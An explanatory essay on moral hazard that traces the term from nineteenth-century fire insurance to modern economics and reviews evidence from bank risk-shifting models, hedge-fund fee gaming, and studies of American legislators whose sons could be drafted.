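# Moral hazard in high-stakes institutions: how people take risks when others bear the losses

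## What is moral hazard, and what would count as evidence of it?

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurers coined the term in the nineteenth century. Economists now apply it to almost any arrangement in which one party chooses a risk and another bears the loss if it goes wrong, such as a bank and the taxpayer, a manager and the shareholders, or a government and its conscripts. The economist Frank Knight used the term about as broadly as anyone has. According to *The Morals of Moral Hazard* (McCaffrey, 2016), in 1921 he saw moral hazard wherever there is "the assumption by one person of the consequences of another person's decisions".

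Suppose a shopkeeper with bad wiring can pay $1,000 for a repair that cuts the chance of a fire over the coming year from 3 percent to 1 percent. A fire would do $100,000 of damage, so the repair saves $2,000 on average, and a shopkeeper without insurance has good reason to pay for it. If a policy covers the whole loss, the insurer gets that saving, but the shopkeeper still pays for the repair. How much insurance changes his behavior depends on his personal exposure, the share of a possible loss that falls on the person who decides (popularly called "skin in the game"). With these figures, the repair is worth its price to him only if he would bear more than half of the damage.

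Moral hazard can arise in the same way at a bank whose deposits are guaranteed by the state. Depositors who know that the state will repay them have little reason to ask what the bank does with their savings, so the bank can move from safe mortgages into speculative building loans without having to offer them higher interest. If the loans are repaid, the owners keep the profit. If enough of them fail, the owners lose their stake and the state pays the depositors. None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, or even to think about the guarantee very often.

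### From fire insurance to economics

The insurers who coined the term "moral hazard" were concerned largely or entirely with dishonesty. The legal scholar Tom Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, found the earliest use in an American fire-insurance guide first published in 1862, where it meant the danger that owners would have motives to burn their property or let it burn. American insurers already knew of the problem in the 1850s, according to the magazine Financial History (2011). Pearson (2002), in *Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth- and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes the imperfect methods early British insurance offices used to judge customers they could no longer know personally.

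In an 1867 guide, the insurer Aetna told its agents to look into the moral hazard before anything else: whether the applicant was quarrelsome, short of money or trying to sell out, and whether his stock was old and unsalable. Baker reads the insurers as having mixed two ideas, character and temptation. Some people were more likely to cheat or be careless, and some policies, especially those that insured a building for more than it was worth, would tempt nearly anyone. The companies charged more to insure a wooden building in a brick town, but they refused applicants of bad character at any price. To limit temptation, they tried to write policies under which nobody could profit from a fire. Modern studies of moral hazard still deal with both ideas, which correspond roughly to selection and incentive.

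Kenneth Arrow brought the term into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He argued that insurance works best when policyholders cannot control the event they are insured against, but that in practice they always have some influence over it. Carelessness affects the chance of a fire, and the cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how readily he goes. Arrow saw this as a practical limit on insurance, but did not believe it weakened the case for having far more of it. He also recognized that insurance could change behavior for the better. Without it, a cautious patient may forgo a treatment worth more than it costs, for fear of paying and then not recovering.

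In a short 1968 comment on Arrow's article, Mark Pauly wrote that an insured patient seeks more care as a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", a passage reprinted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. The cost of the extra visit is spread over everyone who buys the policy, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that complete cover may not be the best cover. Arrow accepted that conclusion but replied that conduct can be both rational and perfidious. His example, which McCaffrey quotes, was Judas Iscariot, who profited from his betrayal. Most economists nonetheless followed Pauly and now use the term to describe an incentive, without assigning moral blame.

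The modern theory starts from Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). Grignon, Hurley and colleagues point out in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that Holmstrom cites neither Arrow's article nor Pauly's comment. Holmstrom studies the relation between a principal, whose interests are at stake, and an agent, who makes decisions on the principal's behalf. The principal sees the outcome but not the agent's conduct, and the outcome depends on both conduct and luck.

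One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could watch him work, the best contract would pay a flat wage for an agreed effort, and the owner would bear all the risk. Since the owner cannot watch, the repairman would make no effort for a flat wage, so his pay has to rise with the running time. This exposes him to unwanted risk for which he must be compensated, so the owner does not offer the strongest possible incentive. With Holmstrom's numbers, the repairman makes half as much effort under the best available contract as he would if the owner could watch, and the machine runs half as long on average.

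Holmstrom concluded from the model that any information about the agent's conduct, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, which is a reason to pay for inspectors. He also concluded that accident insurance should include a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays himself. He noted in passing that the agent's wealth limits how much any contract can take from him. That limit matters a good deal when the possible harm exceeds his wealth.

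Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularized the idea in *Skin in the Game* (2018), but his claim is broader than the economists'. He considers it unfair for one person to collect the gains while another bears the losses, whatever the effect on incentives. He also argues that bearing one's own losses weeds out people who take foolish risks, while those who take such risks with other people's money or lives remain. This filtering could make a profession safer even if none of its members changed their behavior. It is a different mechanism from moral hazard, so evidence of it does not show that people take more risks when others bear the losses.

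### How a decision-maker escapes a loss

Holmstrom's principal can protect himself by withholding pay, insisting on a deductible or sending someone to inspect the wiring. The neighbours whose houses burn down along with the shop have no contract through which to do this. Economists call their loss an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. Where most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, neither party to the contract gains by insisting on care, so the pressure to take care has to come from the law or from conscience.

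Decision-makers avoid a loss by four main routes, and one decision may involve several of them.

The law may cap the losses a risk-taker bears. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested, so a shareholder who put in $10,000 loses $10,000 whether the failure costs the creditors a million dollars or a billion. Small losses still come out of the owners' investment. Because the cap protects owners only from losses beyond that investment, it weakens their caution about rare, ruinous outcomes.

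A third party, usually the state, may also step in to cover the losses. Rescue is less certain than a legal cap, and the expectation of it alters conduct. Bankers who count on a rescue may gamble even if it never comes, and a rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have encouraged the gamble before it. A study that only counts past bailouts will therefore miss some of the moral hazard.

A head of government who orders an invasion, or a general who orders an assault, sends other people into danger. Those people may be killed or maimed, and no later payment can make up for that.

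The last route is timing. A manager may collect a bonus this year on loans that will go bad in five years. Even without legal protection or a rescue, he may have spent the bonus or changed employers by the time the loss arrives. This is more likely the longer the loss takes to appear.

These routes seldom remove all of a person's exposure to loss. Grignon and colleagues explain that health economists have worried little about insured people neglecting their health, because no policy covers the pain of an illness or the chance of dying from it. There is little evidence either way, and a review they cite found only four empirical studies. Baker makes a similar point about insurance in general, which he says affects how people recover from losses more than how they prevent them. A chief executive whose liability is capped and whose bonus has already been paid could still lose his reputation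 and possibly go to prison. Anyone who predicts recklessness from the protection alone overlooks these remaining risks.

### Three other explanations for the same behaviour

The shop from the earlier example is now fully insured and still has bad wiring. Moral hazard explains this only if the owner would have called the electrician had he been uninsured. But at least three other explanations are possible.

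An insured man who never repairs anything may have been that way before he bought insurance, and may have bought it for that reason. This is selection, in which protection attracts risk-takers rather than creating them. The equivalent in institutions is that bold people seek posts where somebody else bears the losses from their mistakes. Withdrawing the protection doesn't change how those people behave, although different people may apply for the posts over time.

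He may be overconfident. If he believes the chance of fire is a tenth of what it really is, he will expect the repair to save him only $200 and will refuse to spend $1,000 on it, even if he would bear all the damage himself. Making people bear more of a loss has little effect if they don't expect it to happen.

Or he may know the odds and want to take the risk anyway. Some people like risk and would make the same choice with their own money at stake. You can object to that preference in someone who runs a bank or an army, but making him liable for the losses would not obviously change it.

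Suppose fires occur in 3 percent of insured shops and 1 percent of uninsured ones. Moral hazard would produce that gap, but so would careless owners being more likely to buy insurance, even if being insured changed nobody's behavior. The same pattern appears in institutions if people who are very confident or enjoy taking risks are more likely to get jobs that shield them from losses. Existing danger may also be the reason for the protection, as when shops in dangerous districts buy insurance or governments guarantee banks already in trouble.

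The gap can also understate moral hazard. Cautious owners may buy more insurance and also look after their wiring, while overconfident owners see little point in a policy. With enough owners of both kinds, insured shops would burn less often than uninsured ones even if insurance made every insured owner a little more careless. With the same data on more shops, we could measure the gap more precisely, but we still couldn't tell what caused it.

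### How researchers isolate the effect of protection

To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to observe the same people, or people who are similar in relevant ways, under different degrees of exposure to losses. The difference in exposure must come from something they did not choose.

Random assignment occasionally makes that possible. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned families to health plans that required them to pay different shares of the bill. A Cato Institute review puts the resulting elasticity of demand at about 0.2, meaning that a 10 percent cut in the price raised the use of care by roughly 2 percent.

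More often researchers have to wait for a natural experiment, an event outside the subjects' control that changes one group's situation and not another's. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants than places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and drew names by lottery. Because luck decided who won, neither temperament nor illness could explain a later difference between the two groups as a whole. Finkelstein (2014), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, estimated that Medicaid raised annual medical spending by about 25 percent. Both results show that people respond to who pays, but they concern what people do once they want treatment, which is the easier half of the subject. No comparable lottery has yet assigned people to run banks or serve as president.

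When there is no lottery, researchers often use a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a country begins to guarantee deposits in its northern banks but not its southern ones. The table gives invented figures for the share of each region's lending that goes into high-risk loans.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (new guarantee) | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| South (no guarantee) | 9% | 11% | +2 points |

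Subtracting the southern rise of 2 points from the northern rise of 6 leaves 4 points as the estimate of the guarantee's effect. The northern rise alone overstates the effect because lending became riskier everywhere, perhaps in a boom. The 5-point gap between the regions in the later year also overstates it, because northern banks were already a little bolder. If the same bankers are in charge before and after, their fixed traits cancel out, including boldness, overconfidence and a taste for gambling.

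This conclusion depends on the assumption that the north would also have risen by 2 points without the guarantee. Researchers check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it. If the legislature chose the north because a property boom was starting there, the 4 points combine the effects of the boom and the guarantee. Over time, the guarantee also attracts bolder owners to northern banking, so selection again becomes part of the explanation. A quick change among existing bankers is therefore better evidence of moral hazard than a slow change over twenty years.

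A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cutoff set by a rule. Suppose the guarantee covers only banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A bank with $9.9 billion and a bank with $10.1 billion are nearly alike, so if risky lending drops abruptly just above the cutoff, the guarantee is the most likely reason, provided that no other rule changes there. A gradual change with size would not show that the guarantee was responsible, because large and small banks differ in many other ways. Age limits and narrowly won elections allow the same kind of comparison.

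The method is unreliable when those being studied can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A reckless bank might sell assets to get below $10 billion and gain protection, so researchers check for an unusually large number of banks just under that size. Even a clean result applies only near the threshold, so a jump in risk-taking among $10 billion banks is weak evidence of how a bank a hundred times as large behaves.

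## Why can a losing gamble be attractive to someone who does not bear the loss?

A small bank has assets of 100, in millions of dollars, and owes 95 of that to its depositors. The remaining 5 is the owners' own money. Under a safe plan the assets will be worth 102 in a year, so the depositors get their 95 back and the owners keep 7. The alternative is a gamble that turns the assets into 115 or 80 at even odds. That averages 97.5, less than the bank has now. (To keep the sums short, deposits earn no interest and the owners know the odds.)

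Owners who had to cover any shortfall themselves would average 2.5 from the gamble and would turn it down. Limited liability means they do not have to cover it.

| | Assets | Depositors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 95 | 7 |
| Gamble succeeds | 115 | 95 | 20 |
| Gamble fails | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Gamble on average | 97.5 | 87.5 | 10 |

On average, the gamble leaves the owners 3 better off than the safe plan and the depositors 7.5 worse off, a combined loss of 4.5. Economists call it risk-shifting when owners choose a riskier course because they receive the gains while creditors bear part of the losses. Owners who neither enjoy risk nor misjudge it will still choose the gamble if they prefer an average payoff of 10 to one of 7.

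The standard account is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They calculate the owners' gain as the creditors' loss minus the fall in the value of the whole firm, which for this bank is 7.5 minus 4.5. Owners therefore profit from reducing their own firm's value as long as the creditors lose more than the firm does. Jensen and Meckling give the example of an entrepreneur who has $10,000 in a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. They argue that nobody would lend it because he would have a strong incentive to take long shots, and they compare him to a man playing poker with borrowed money. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had already published a numerical example of the same conflict in 1972, but thought it probably unimportant in practice because a good investment usually helps both owners and creditors. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle how much it matters,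 which seems right.

They also described the owners' shares as an option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a fixed price. In effect, the bank's owners can buy its assets from the depositors for 95. They use that right if the assets are worth 115 and let it lapse if the assets are worth 80. Spreading the outcomes further apart makes the right more valuable, because the holder gets more in the good case and still loses nothing in the bad one. If the gamble yielded 125 or 70, it would still average 97.5, but the owners would receive 15 on average.

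In *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977), Robert Merton applied the same reasoning to a guarantor. If the state has promised the depositors their 95, it must pay 15 when the gamble fails. The guarantee works like a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, because the bank can hand its assets to the state for 95 however little they are worth. That right costs the state nothing under the safe plan, 7.5 on average under the gamble, and 12.5 under the wider gamble. Merton showed that the standard formula for pricing options also gives the cost of a guarantee. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, which adapts his method to digital currencies, lists the value and volatility of the assets among the inputs. The owners can change that volatility by choosing riskier assets, so a guarantor can't estimate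 its cost from the bank's debts alone.

### What would make the owners choose safety

Suppose the bank owes only 75 and the owners have put in 25. The safe plan now gives the owners 27. The gamble gives them either 40 or 5, an average of 22.5, so they prefer the safe plan. The two plans are the same as before, but the whole loss of 20 now comes out of the owners' money. If deposits are 89 and the owners have put in 11, both plans give them an average of 13. If they have put in more than 11, the safe plan gives them more on average.

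Creditors can also protect themselves if they expect the gamble. In the earlier example with deposits of 95, but without a guarantee, depositors who expect the gamble will demand a promise of 110, because an even chance of 110 or 80 is worth 95. That leaves the owners with 5 or nothing, an average of 2.5, which is half of what they put in, so they decline. Jensen and Meckling conclude that creditors with accurate expectations do not lose from risk-shifting. The owners bear the cost through the terms on which they borrow.

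The owners would therefore like to commit themselves to the safe plan. If depositors believed they would follow it, the depositors would accept a promise of 95 and the owners would end up with 7. Otherwise the owners turn the terms down and keep their 5, so being believed is worth 2 to them. They would pay for audits or accept restrictions costing up to that amount. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that a loan contract can completely rule out risk-shifting, because it would have to cover most of the firm's operations in such detail that the creditors would almost be managing the firm.

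A state guarantee removes this check. Depositors will accept a promise of 95 whatever the bank does, so the owners get the full 10 from the gamble. The state could restore the check by charging 7.5 in advance for the gamble and nothing for the safe plan, which would again leave the owners with 2.5 from the gamble. A flat fee wouldn't work because it takes the same amount from both plans, so the gamble would still pay the owners 3 more. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argues that for this reason fixed-price deposit insurance is not viable without regulation.

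A law could also charge the owners extra whenever the bank cannot repay its depositors. The gamble fails half the time, so each 1 of charge lowers the owners' average payoff by 0.5, and any charge above 6 makes the safe plan better for them. Double liability, a historical rule, could charge shareholders up to the paid-in value of their shares, which for these owners is at most 5. They would still take the gamble, because it would average 7.5, slightly more than the safe plan.

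The same arithmetic applies to charter value, the future profits a bank loses if it fails. A bank with a local monopoly might expect years of profits. If those profits are worth more than 6 today, the owners choose safety even without a fine. Keeley used this to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, so banks had less to lose and took on more risk.

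Charter value discourages gambling, but part of it may come from the guarantee itself. Thomson (1987) lists federal deposit guarantees among the sources of a savings bank's charter value, along with monopoly profits and subsidized loans. Underpriced insurance therefore gives the owners both a reason to gamble and something valuable to lose. If regulators let a failed bank stay open, its owners keep that value and the deterrent disappears.

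The threshold of 6 also depends on the gamble failing half the time. The charge must exceed the owners' average advantage from the gamble divided by the chance of failure, which here is 3 divided by one half. If another gamble offered the same advantage but failed only 1% of the time, the charge would have to exceed 300, three times the bank's assets. Deterring rare disasters with punishment afterwards therefore takes penalties that few people could pay.

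### When the equity is already gone

Now suppose some old loans go bad before the owners have chosen a plan, and the assets fall from 100 to 90. The bank still owes 95. The safe plan still adds 2, bringing the assets to 92, all of which goes to the depositors. The gamble still adds 15 or loses 20, leaving assets of 105 or 70. The owners are certain to get nothing under the safe plan, but they get an average of 5 from the gamble. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking long odds when close to ruin because a further loss costs the decision-maker nothing. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for much the same reason.

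Hardly any gamble is too poor to attract owners in this position. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of leaving assets of 105 and a nine-in-ten chance of leaving 40 would leave 46.5 on average, about half of what the safe plan would preserve. Yet the owners would prefer it, because they would receive an average of 1 from the gamble and nothing from the safe plan.

The penalties that kept the healthy bank safe now encourage the gamble, because the owners can no longer avoid them by being careful. Suppose the owners must pay an extra 8 if the bank fails, which was enough to deter the original gamble. With assets of 90, the safe plan leads to certain failure, so the owners lose 8. The gamble gives them an even chance of keeping 10 or paying 8, an average gain of 1. Charter value has the same effect, since the safe plan is now certain to forfeit it and the gamble might save it.

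In this example, the charge of 8 no longer deters gambling once the assets fall below 98. The owners then do better by gambling, even though nearly 3 of their own money is still in the bank. A supervisor who waits until the bank cannot pay its depositors therefore acts too late. It would be safer to close the bank earlier or make the owners put in more money, but someone has to notice the losses first, and the owners have little reason to report them.

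Owners with nothing left at stake also neglect good investments, a form of moral hazard that involves too little care rather than the excessive risk of the gamble. Suppose they could spend 2 of their own money chasing overdue loans, which would bring in 4. The bank would then have 96, the depositors would take 95 and the owners would get back only 1 of the 2 they spent. They would refuse, although the work would bring in twice what it costs. Jensen and Meckling credit this point to the economist Stewart Myers.

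### Losses that arrive late

The bank's owners learn within a year whether they have won. Other gambles can look successful for a decade.

Suppose a manager looks after $100 million of other people's money. Each year his strategy has a 95 percent chance of gaining $5 million and a 5 percent chance of losing everything, for an expected loss of $250,000. He collects 20 percent of each gain, or $1 million in a good year, and never has to pay any back. The chance of ten years without a loss is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 percent. If he pays out the gains each year so that the fund stays at $100 million, he can expect to collect about $7.6 million over the decade, while his investors can expect to lose about $9.6 million.

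Investors learn little from ten good years. Suppose one manager in ten has the skill to earn 5 percent a year with no risk of collapse, and the other nine use this strategy. If a manager goes ten years without a collapse, the chance that the manager is skilled rises from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that moral hazard does the most damage when losses are rare and very large. An agent who shares only in the gains, and whose principal judges him on past results, does best by taking risks that seldom produce losses but produce very large ones when they do. His record looks excellent until such a loss happens. Taleb and Sandis say economists studying moral hazard had paid too little attention to cases where nobody can estimate the worst outcomes from the record. They propose that anyone who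 might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage, which they consider necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

Such a strategy isn't hard to build. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager, Oz, who raises $100 million and finds an event with a 10 percent chance of happening in the coming year, such as a stock-market crash or a major hurricane in Florida. He sells other traders $110 million of insurance against it for $11 million. He puts $110 million into government bonds to cover possible claims and spends the remaining $1 million on computer terminals and staff. If the event doesn't happen that year, the fund reports a gross return of $15.4 million and Oz nets over $3 million. He has nearly a 60 percent chance of going five years without the event happening.

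*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), a fuller version of the argument, proves that an unskilled manager can copy the record of any skilled one for as long as he is lucky. Suppose the skilled manager beats the market by 10 percent every year. The mimic arranges a bet that multiplies the fund by 1.1 with probability 1/1.1, about 91 percent, and wipes it out otherwise. The bet adds nothing on average, so it requires no skill. The chance that he matches the skilled manager for ten years is (1/1.1)^10, or 38.6 percent. Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to investors whether he is a con artist or sincerely believes he can outsmart the market.

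Foster and Young then test the usual repairs to the contract. One is a high-water mark, under which the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The mimic's fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses, so the rule does not reduce his bonus. Making him wait ten years for his bonus works a little better. With $100 million at the start and safe bonds paying 5 percent, he receives $43.3 million if the fund survives. The chance of survival is 38.6 percent, so his expected bonus is about $17 million, although Foster and Young report the full $43.3 million as the expected bonus. Even $17 million is a lot of money for someone with no skill, and he collects management fees while he waits.

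Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not separate skilled managers from mimics either. It changes their expected wealth in the same proportion, and a manager may be able to offset his share of the losses with trades elsewhere. Any penalty that keeps out risk-neutral mimics also keeps out the skilled managers they imitate. Suppose each manager has to deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. The mimic loses the deposit 61.4 percent of the time, so he stays away unless the fee for ten good years is above about $15.9 million. The skilled manager could gain the same $15.9 million by investing the $10 million himself, so he also stays away unless the fee is higher than that.

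Foster and Young's later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the conclusion to clawbacks, which take back bonuses already paid. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone, and deferral and clawbacks fail unless investors can also see what the managers hold and how they trade. Inspection is therefore still useful, as Holmstrom's model would suggest, but full inspection may not be necessary. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2015) reports work by He and colleagues showing that the result can change if the investor closes the fund at a set level of loss and the manager's own deposit offsets the losses.

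Lagziel and Lehrer show that skill does not solve the problem when managers compete. In their example, two firms can buy a bond that pays 5 percent for certain or one that pays 5.1 percent with probability 60 percent and nothing otherwise, which averages about 3 percent. An investor promises new money to whichever firm earns more that year. A firm that picks the risky bond beats a cautious rival 60 percent of the time, so both firms pick it, although everyone would earn more if both chose the safe one. They also prove that no bonus plan based on results gives the right incentives in every market. An investor who knows the market can design a plan that works there, but it may fail when new investments appear.

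### When bearing the whole loss makes people too cautious

Making the bank's owners cover every loss would end the original gamble, but it would also discourage them from taking some worthwhile risks. Holmstrom's repairman wanted extra pay for bearing risk he disliked, but a risk-averse person who chooses the projects can instead avoid the risk by turning down good projects.

Suppose the bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95 has a single owner, who has another 25 outside it. Her dislike of risk is fairly ordinary, in that an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth is worth no more to her than keeping what she has. Besides the bad gamble, she can now take a sound risk that yields 130 or 80 at even odds, for an average of 105, which is 3 more than the safe plan yields. If either risk fails, the depositors are left 15 short. The safe plan would leave her with total wealth of 32, and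 the table gives the certain wealth that she would value as much as each risk.

| Share of the depositors' loss she covers | Bad gamble (115 or 80) | Sound risk (130 or 80) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 40 percent | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| All | 21.2 | 24.5 |

With no liability, she prefers either risk to the safe plan. With full liability, she refuses both, including the sound risk that would have raised the bank's value on average. If she covers 40 percent of the depositors' loss, she takes the sound risk and refuses the bad gamble. Partial liability works best in this case, which illustrates Holmstrom's trade-off between incentives and insurance.

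The right share depends heavily on how rich and how cautious she is. If she had more than about 96 outside the bank, she would take the sound risk even with full liability. Someone setting the rule would need a rough idea of her wealth and caution, and would also need to know the odds, which a manager like Oz conceals.

Dividing the bank among many owners is another way to make the sound risk bearable, and limited liability makes that easier. Jensen and Meckling report the common argument that few people would buy shares if each purchase put their whole fortune at risk. They also point out that limited liability moves the risk to creditors rather than removing it. Giving creditors control would replace recklessness with excessive caution. Depositors without a guarantee would veto the sound risk, because it costs them 7.5 on average and they get none of the gain.

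## Do political leaders and generals risk more lives when their own are safe?

The worry about rulers who are safe from their own wars is older than the term moral hazard. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a monarch who owns the state, instead of belonging to it, can decide on war "as on a pleasure party" because he gives up none of his dinners, hunts or country houses. Kant expected citizens to be far more careful if the decision needed their consent, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt.

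In the same essay, Kant gave a rival explanation, that rulers have an inclination to make war which "seems inborn in human nature". A ruler who likes war might start one even if he had to fight in it himself. Evidence for the claim about safety therefore has to show that rulers, or people in similar positions, decide differently when they have more to lose.

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) turns Kant's claim into a model. It gives each leader a "political bias", his share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of one weighs the war as the whole country would. A leader with a bias above one gives the gains too much weight.

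Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war destroys 10 in each country, and the winner takes 20 from the loser. Each country can expect to gain 10 in spoils and lose 20, for a net loss of 10. A leader who owns 1 percent of his country's wealth can expect to lose 0.2. If he also takes 1 percent of the spoils, he gains 0.1 on average and prefers peace, but if he takes 3 percent, he gains 0.3 and prefers war. He breaks even at a bias of two, when his share of the gains is twice his share of the losses. Kant's monarch is the extreme case, because his share of the losses is so close to zero that almost any share of the gains is enough to make him prefer war.

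In this model, a leader's bias toward war depends only on the ratio of his share of the spoils to his share of the losses. A leader with a quarter of the nation's wealth at risk is as willing to fight as one with 1 percent at risk if his share of the spoils is proportionally larger. Giving a leader more to lose therefore restrains him only if his prospective gains grow less than proportionally. The ratio can also fall below one. A politician who expects to lose office after a defeat may count the losses too heavily and avoid a war that would benefit the country.

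A biased leader doesn't always go to war, because the other country may pay him not to. Suppose an attacker has a bias of three and his neighbor's leader has a bias of one. The attacker would accept any payment above about 3.3, and the neighbor would pay up to 10 to avoid war, so an enforceable treaty prevents it. If the neighbor's leader instead has a bias of 1.8, he still wouldn't start a war himself, but the prospect of spoils makes him less averse to this one. He would then pay no more than 2, which the attacker refuses, so the two countries fight.

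Jackson and Morelli conclude that if countries can buy peace from each other, at least one of them will choose a biased leader, because he extracts larger payments. In the example, the citizens who picked the attacker collect at least 3.3 without fighting. A leader who is too ready for war may therefore be someone the public wanted rather than someone it failed to control, though citizens may regret the choice if they have misjudged the other side's strength.

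### Legislators with sons of draft age

Nobody can observe a president's private ratio of gains to losses. But for much of the twentieth century, the American army could draft the sons of the politicians who voted on the draft, and those sons' ages are on record. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) used those ages to compare members of Congress who had more or less to lose from the same law.

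The researchers found 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They used newspapers of the time to help work out which side of each vote favored the draft, and settled the question for 140 votes. The answer was not always obvious. Isolationists, for example, supported a 1917 amendment that would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days, because the original bill did not call for volunteers at all. The researchers then used census records, obituaries and official biographies to trace 5,737 children of 2,287 legislators.

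McGuirk and colleagues mainly compared legislators who had a son of draft age with legislators who had a daughter of the same age. Since parents do not choose a child's sex, the two groups should otherwise vote alike. Having sons or daughters might itself change a politician's views, so they compared legislators who had the same number of sons and the same number of daughters but differed in which children happened to be of draft age. The two groups were similar in party, age, income and time in Congress.

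Legislators overall took the pro-draft side in 58 percent of votes. Having a draft-age son lowered that support by 7 to 11 percentage points. The simple averages show a similar gap: 56 percent support among legislators with a draft-age son and 63 percent among those with only a draft-age daughter. The smaller estimates come from comparing legislators within the same vote, and one of them falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If a daughter of that age has a husband or fiancé who could be drafted, her father also has something to lose, and the comparison understates the effect.

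The draft's upper age limit allows a regression discontinuity test. The limit varied between 25 and 45 across these votes, and a legislator whose only son was just too old had nothing more to fear from the draft. Support for conscription jumped by 18.8 points as the son crossed the limit. Among legislators with an only daughter, nothing happened at the same age. (The lower limit is no use for this purpose, because the father of a boy of 17 can see the draft coming.)

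A legislator cannot change his son's age the way a bank can sell assets to get under a regulatory threshold, but he could vote to move the draft's age limits. McGuirk and colleagues therefore kept 37 votes on those limits out of the main analysis. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 35 threatens a son of 32, but it may help a son of 22 by enlarging the pool. Speakers in the 1940 congressional debates claimed that a wide age range would mean taking one registrant in 23, compared with one in 13 under a narrower range. When the researchers looked only at fathers whose children the change would newly cover or release, the result was again negative, at about 11 points in the fullest version of the test.

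They also followed 711 legislators whose children moved into or out of the draft ages while the parent was in Congress. Comparing each legislator's votes over time controls for fixed traits, such as a lifelong dislike of war. Support fell by 6 to 11 points, close to the difference found between legislators, so selection can't easily explain the result.

McGuirk and colleagues found that legislators' support for the draft rose by about 12.5 points between the year before their youngest son became too old to serve and the year after (the paper's introduction gives 12.7). The estimate for that single year is imprecise, but the rise was nearly as large three years after the son aged out, and statistically firmer. A father whose son might have to fight may read more about the war, talk to more veterans and conclude that the draft is bad for everyone. His vote against it would then reflect his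 opinion of the public interest. But he would still know what he had learned after his son aged out, so learning doesn't readily explain the rise in support.

I would not expect knowledge to disappear on a son's birthday, which is why self-interest fits this result better.

A father may also stop thinking about the draft once his own family is safe, because he no longer has to worry about it. That would still be an effect of his personal exposure, and a briefing on the losses from war could not replace it.

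The fathers voted like their colleagues on matters unrelated to the draft, so they had not turned against war in general. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who registered for the draft had only about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle. Service could also mean injury and lost years, and a politician might have to call in favors to keep his son at home. Belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point increase in support for conscription, so a son's exposure to the draft mattered about as much as party loyalty.

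The researchers estimate that if every legislator had been exposed in this way, 30 of the 88 votes won by conscription's supporters would have gone the other way, including Senate votes in 1970 on effectively ending the draft and in 1971 on leaving southeast Asia. This assumes that every legislator would have responded as the exposed fathers did and that nobody would have rewritten the bills to win back their votes, so the estimate is better read as an illustration of the effect's size than as a forecast.

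None of this shows that the fathers of draft-age sons voted more wisely. In 1941, the year the United States entered the Second World War, the House considered extending draftees' service from 12 months to 30. A legislator who opposed the extension for his son's sake might have served the country badly. During the First World War, when the draft was popular, voters were less likely to re-elect legislators with draft-age sons. A father whose son could be drafted may resemble the cautious bank owner who refuses a sound risk because she would bear too much of the loss.

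These were also votes on conscription, not on whether to start a war. A legislator can favor a war and oppose the draft, leaving the fighting to volunteers. His vote then shifts the danger to other people's sons without reducing it. The study is strong evidence that politicians respond to what they personally stand to lose, but only indirect evidence for Kant's claim about how wars begin.

### Leaders who have seen combat

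Heads of government decide whether to start wars, but no draft law divides them into exposed and protected groups, so researchers have looked instead at whether they had faced danger earlier in life. This is a different matter from moral hazard, because a president who fought as a young man may have learned what war is like, but he is as safe in office as one who never served.

Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They counted a leader as having combat experience if he had served in a zone where the enemy might have killed him. They then examined which leaders started militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war. They controlled for the country's power and form of government, the leader's age, and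 recent challenges from other states.

Among leaders who had served in regular militaries, those who had not seen combat were the most likely to start a dispute. Their chance of doing so in a given year was about 18 percent, compared with 12 percent for leaders who had never served. Horowitz and Stam put the increase at 55 percent. Combat veterans, at 13 percent, were hardly different from leaders with no service. Leaders with service but no combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush, were also more likely to start wars.

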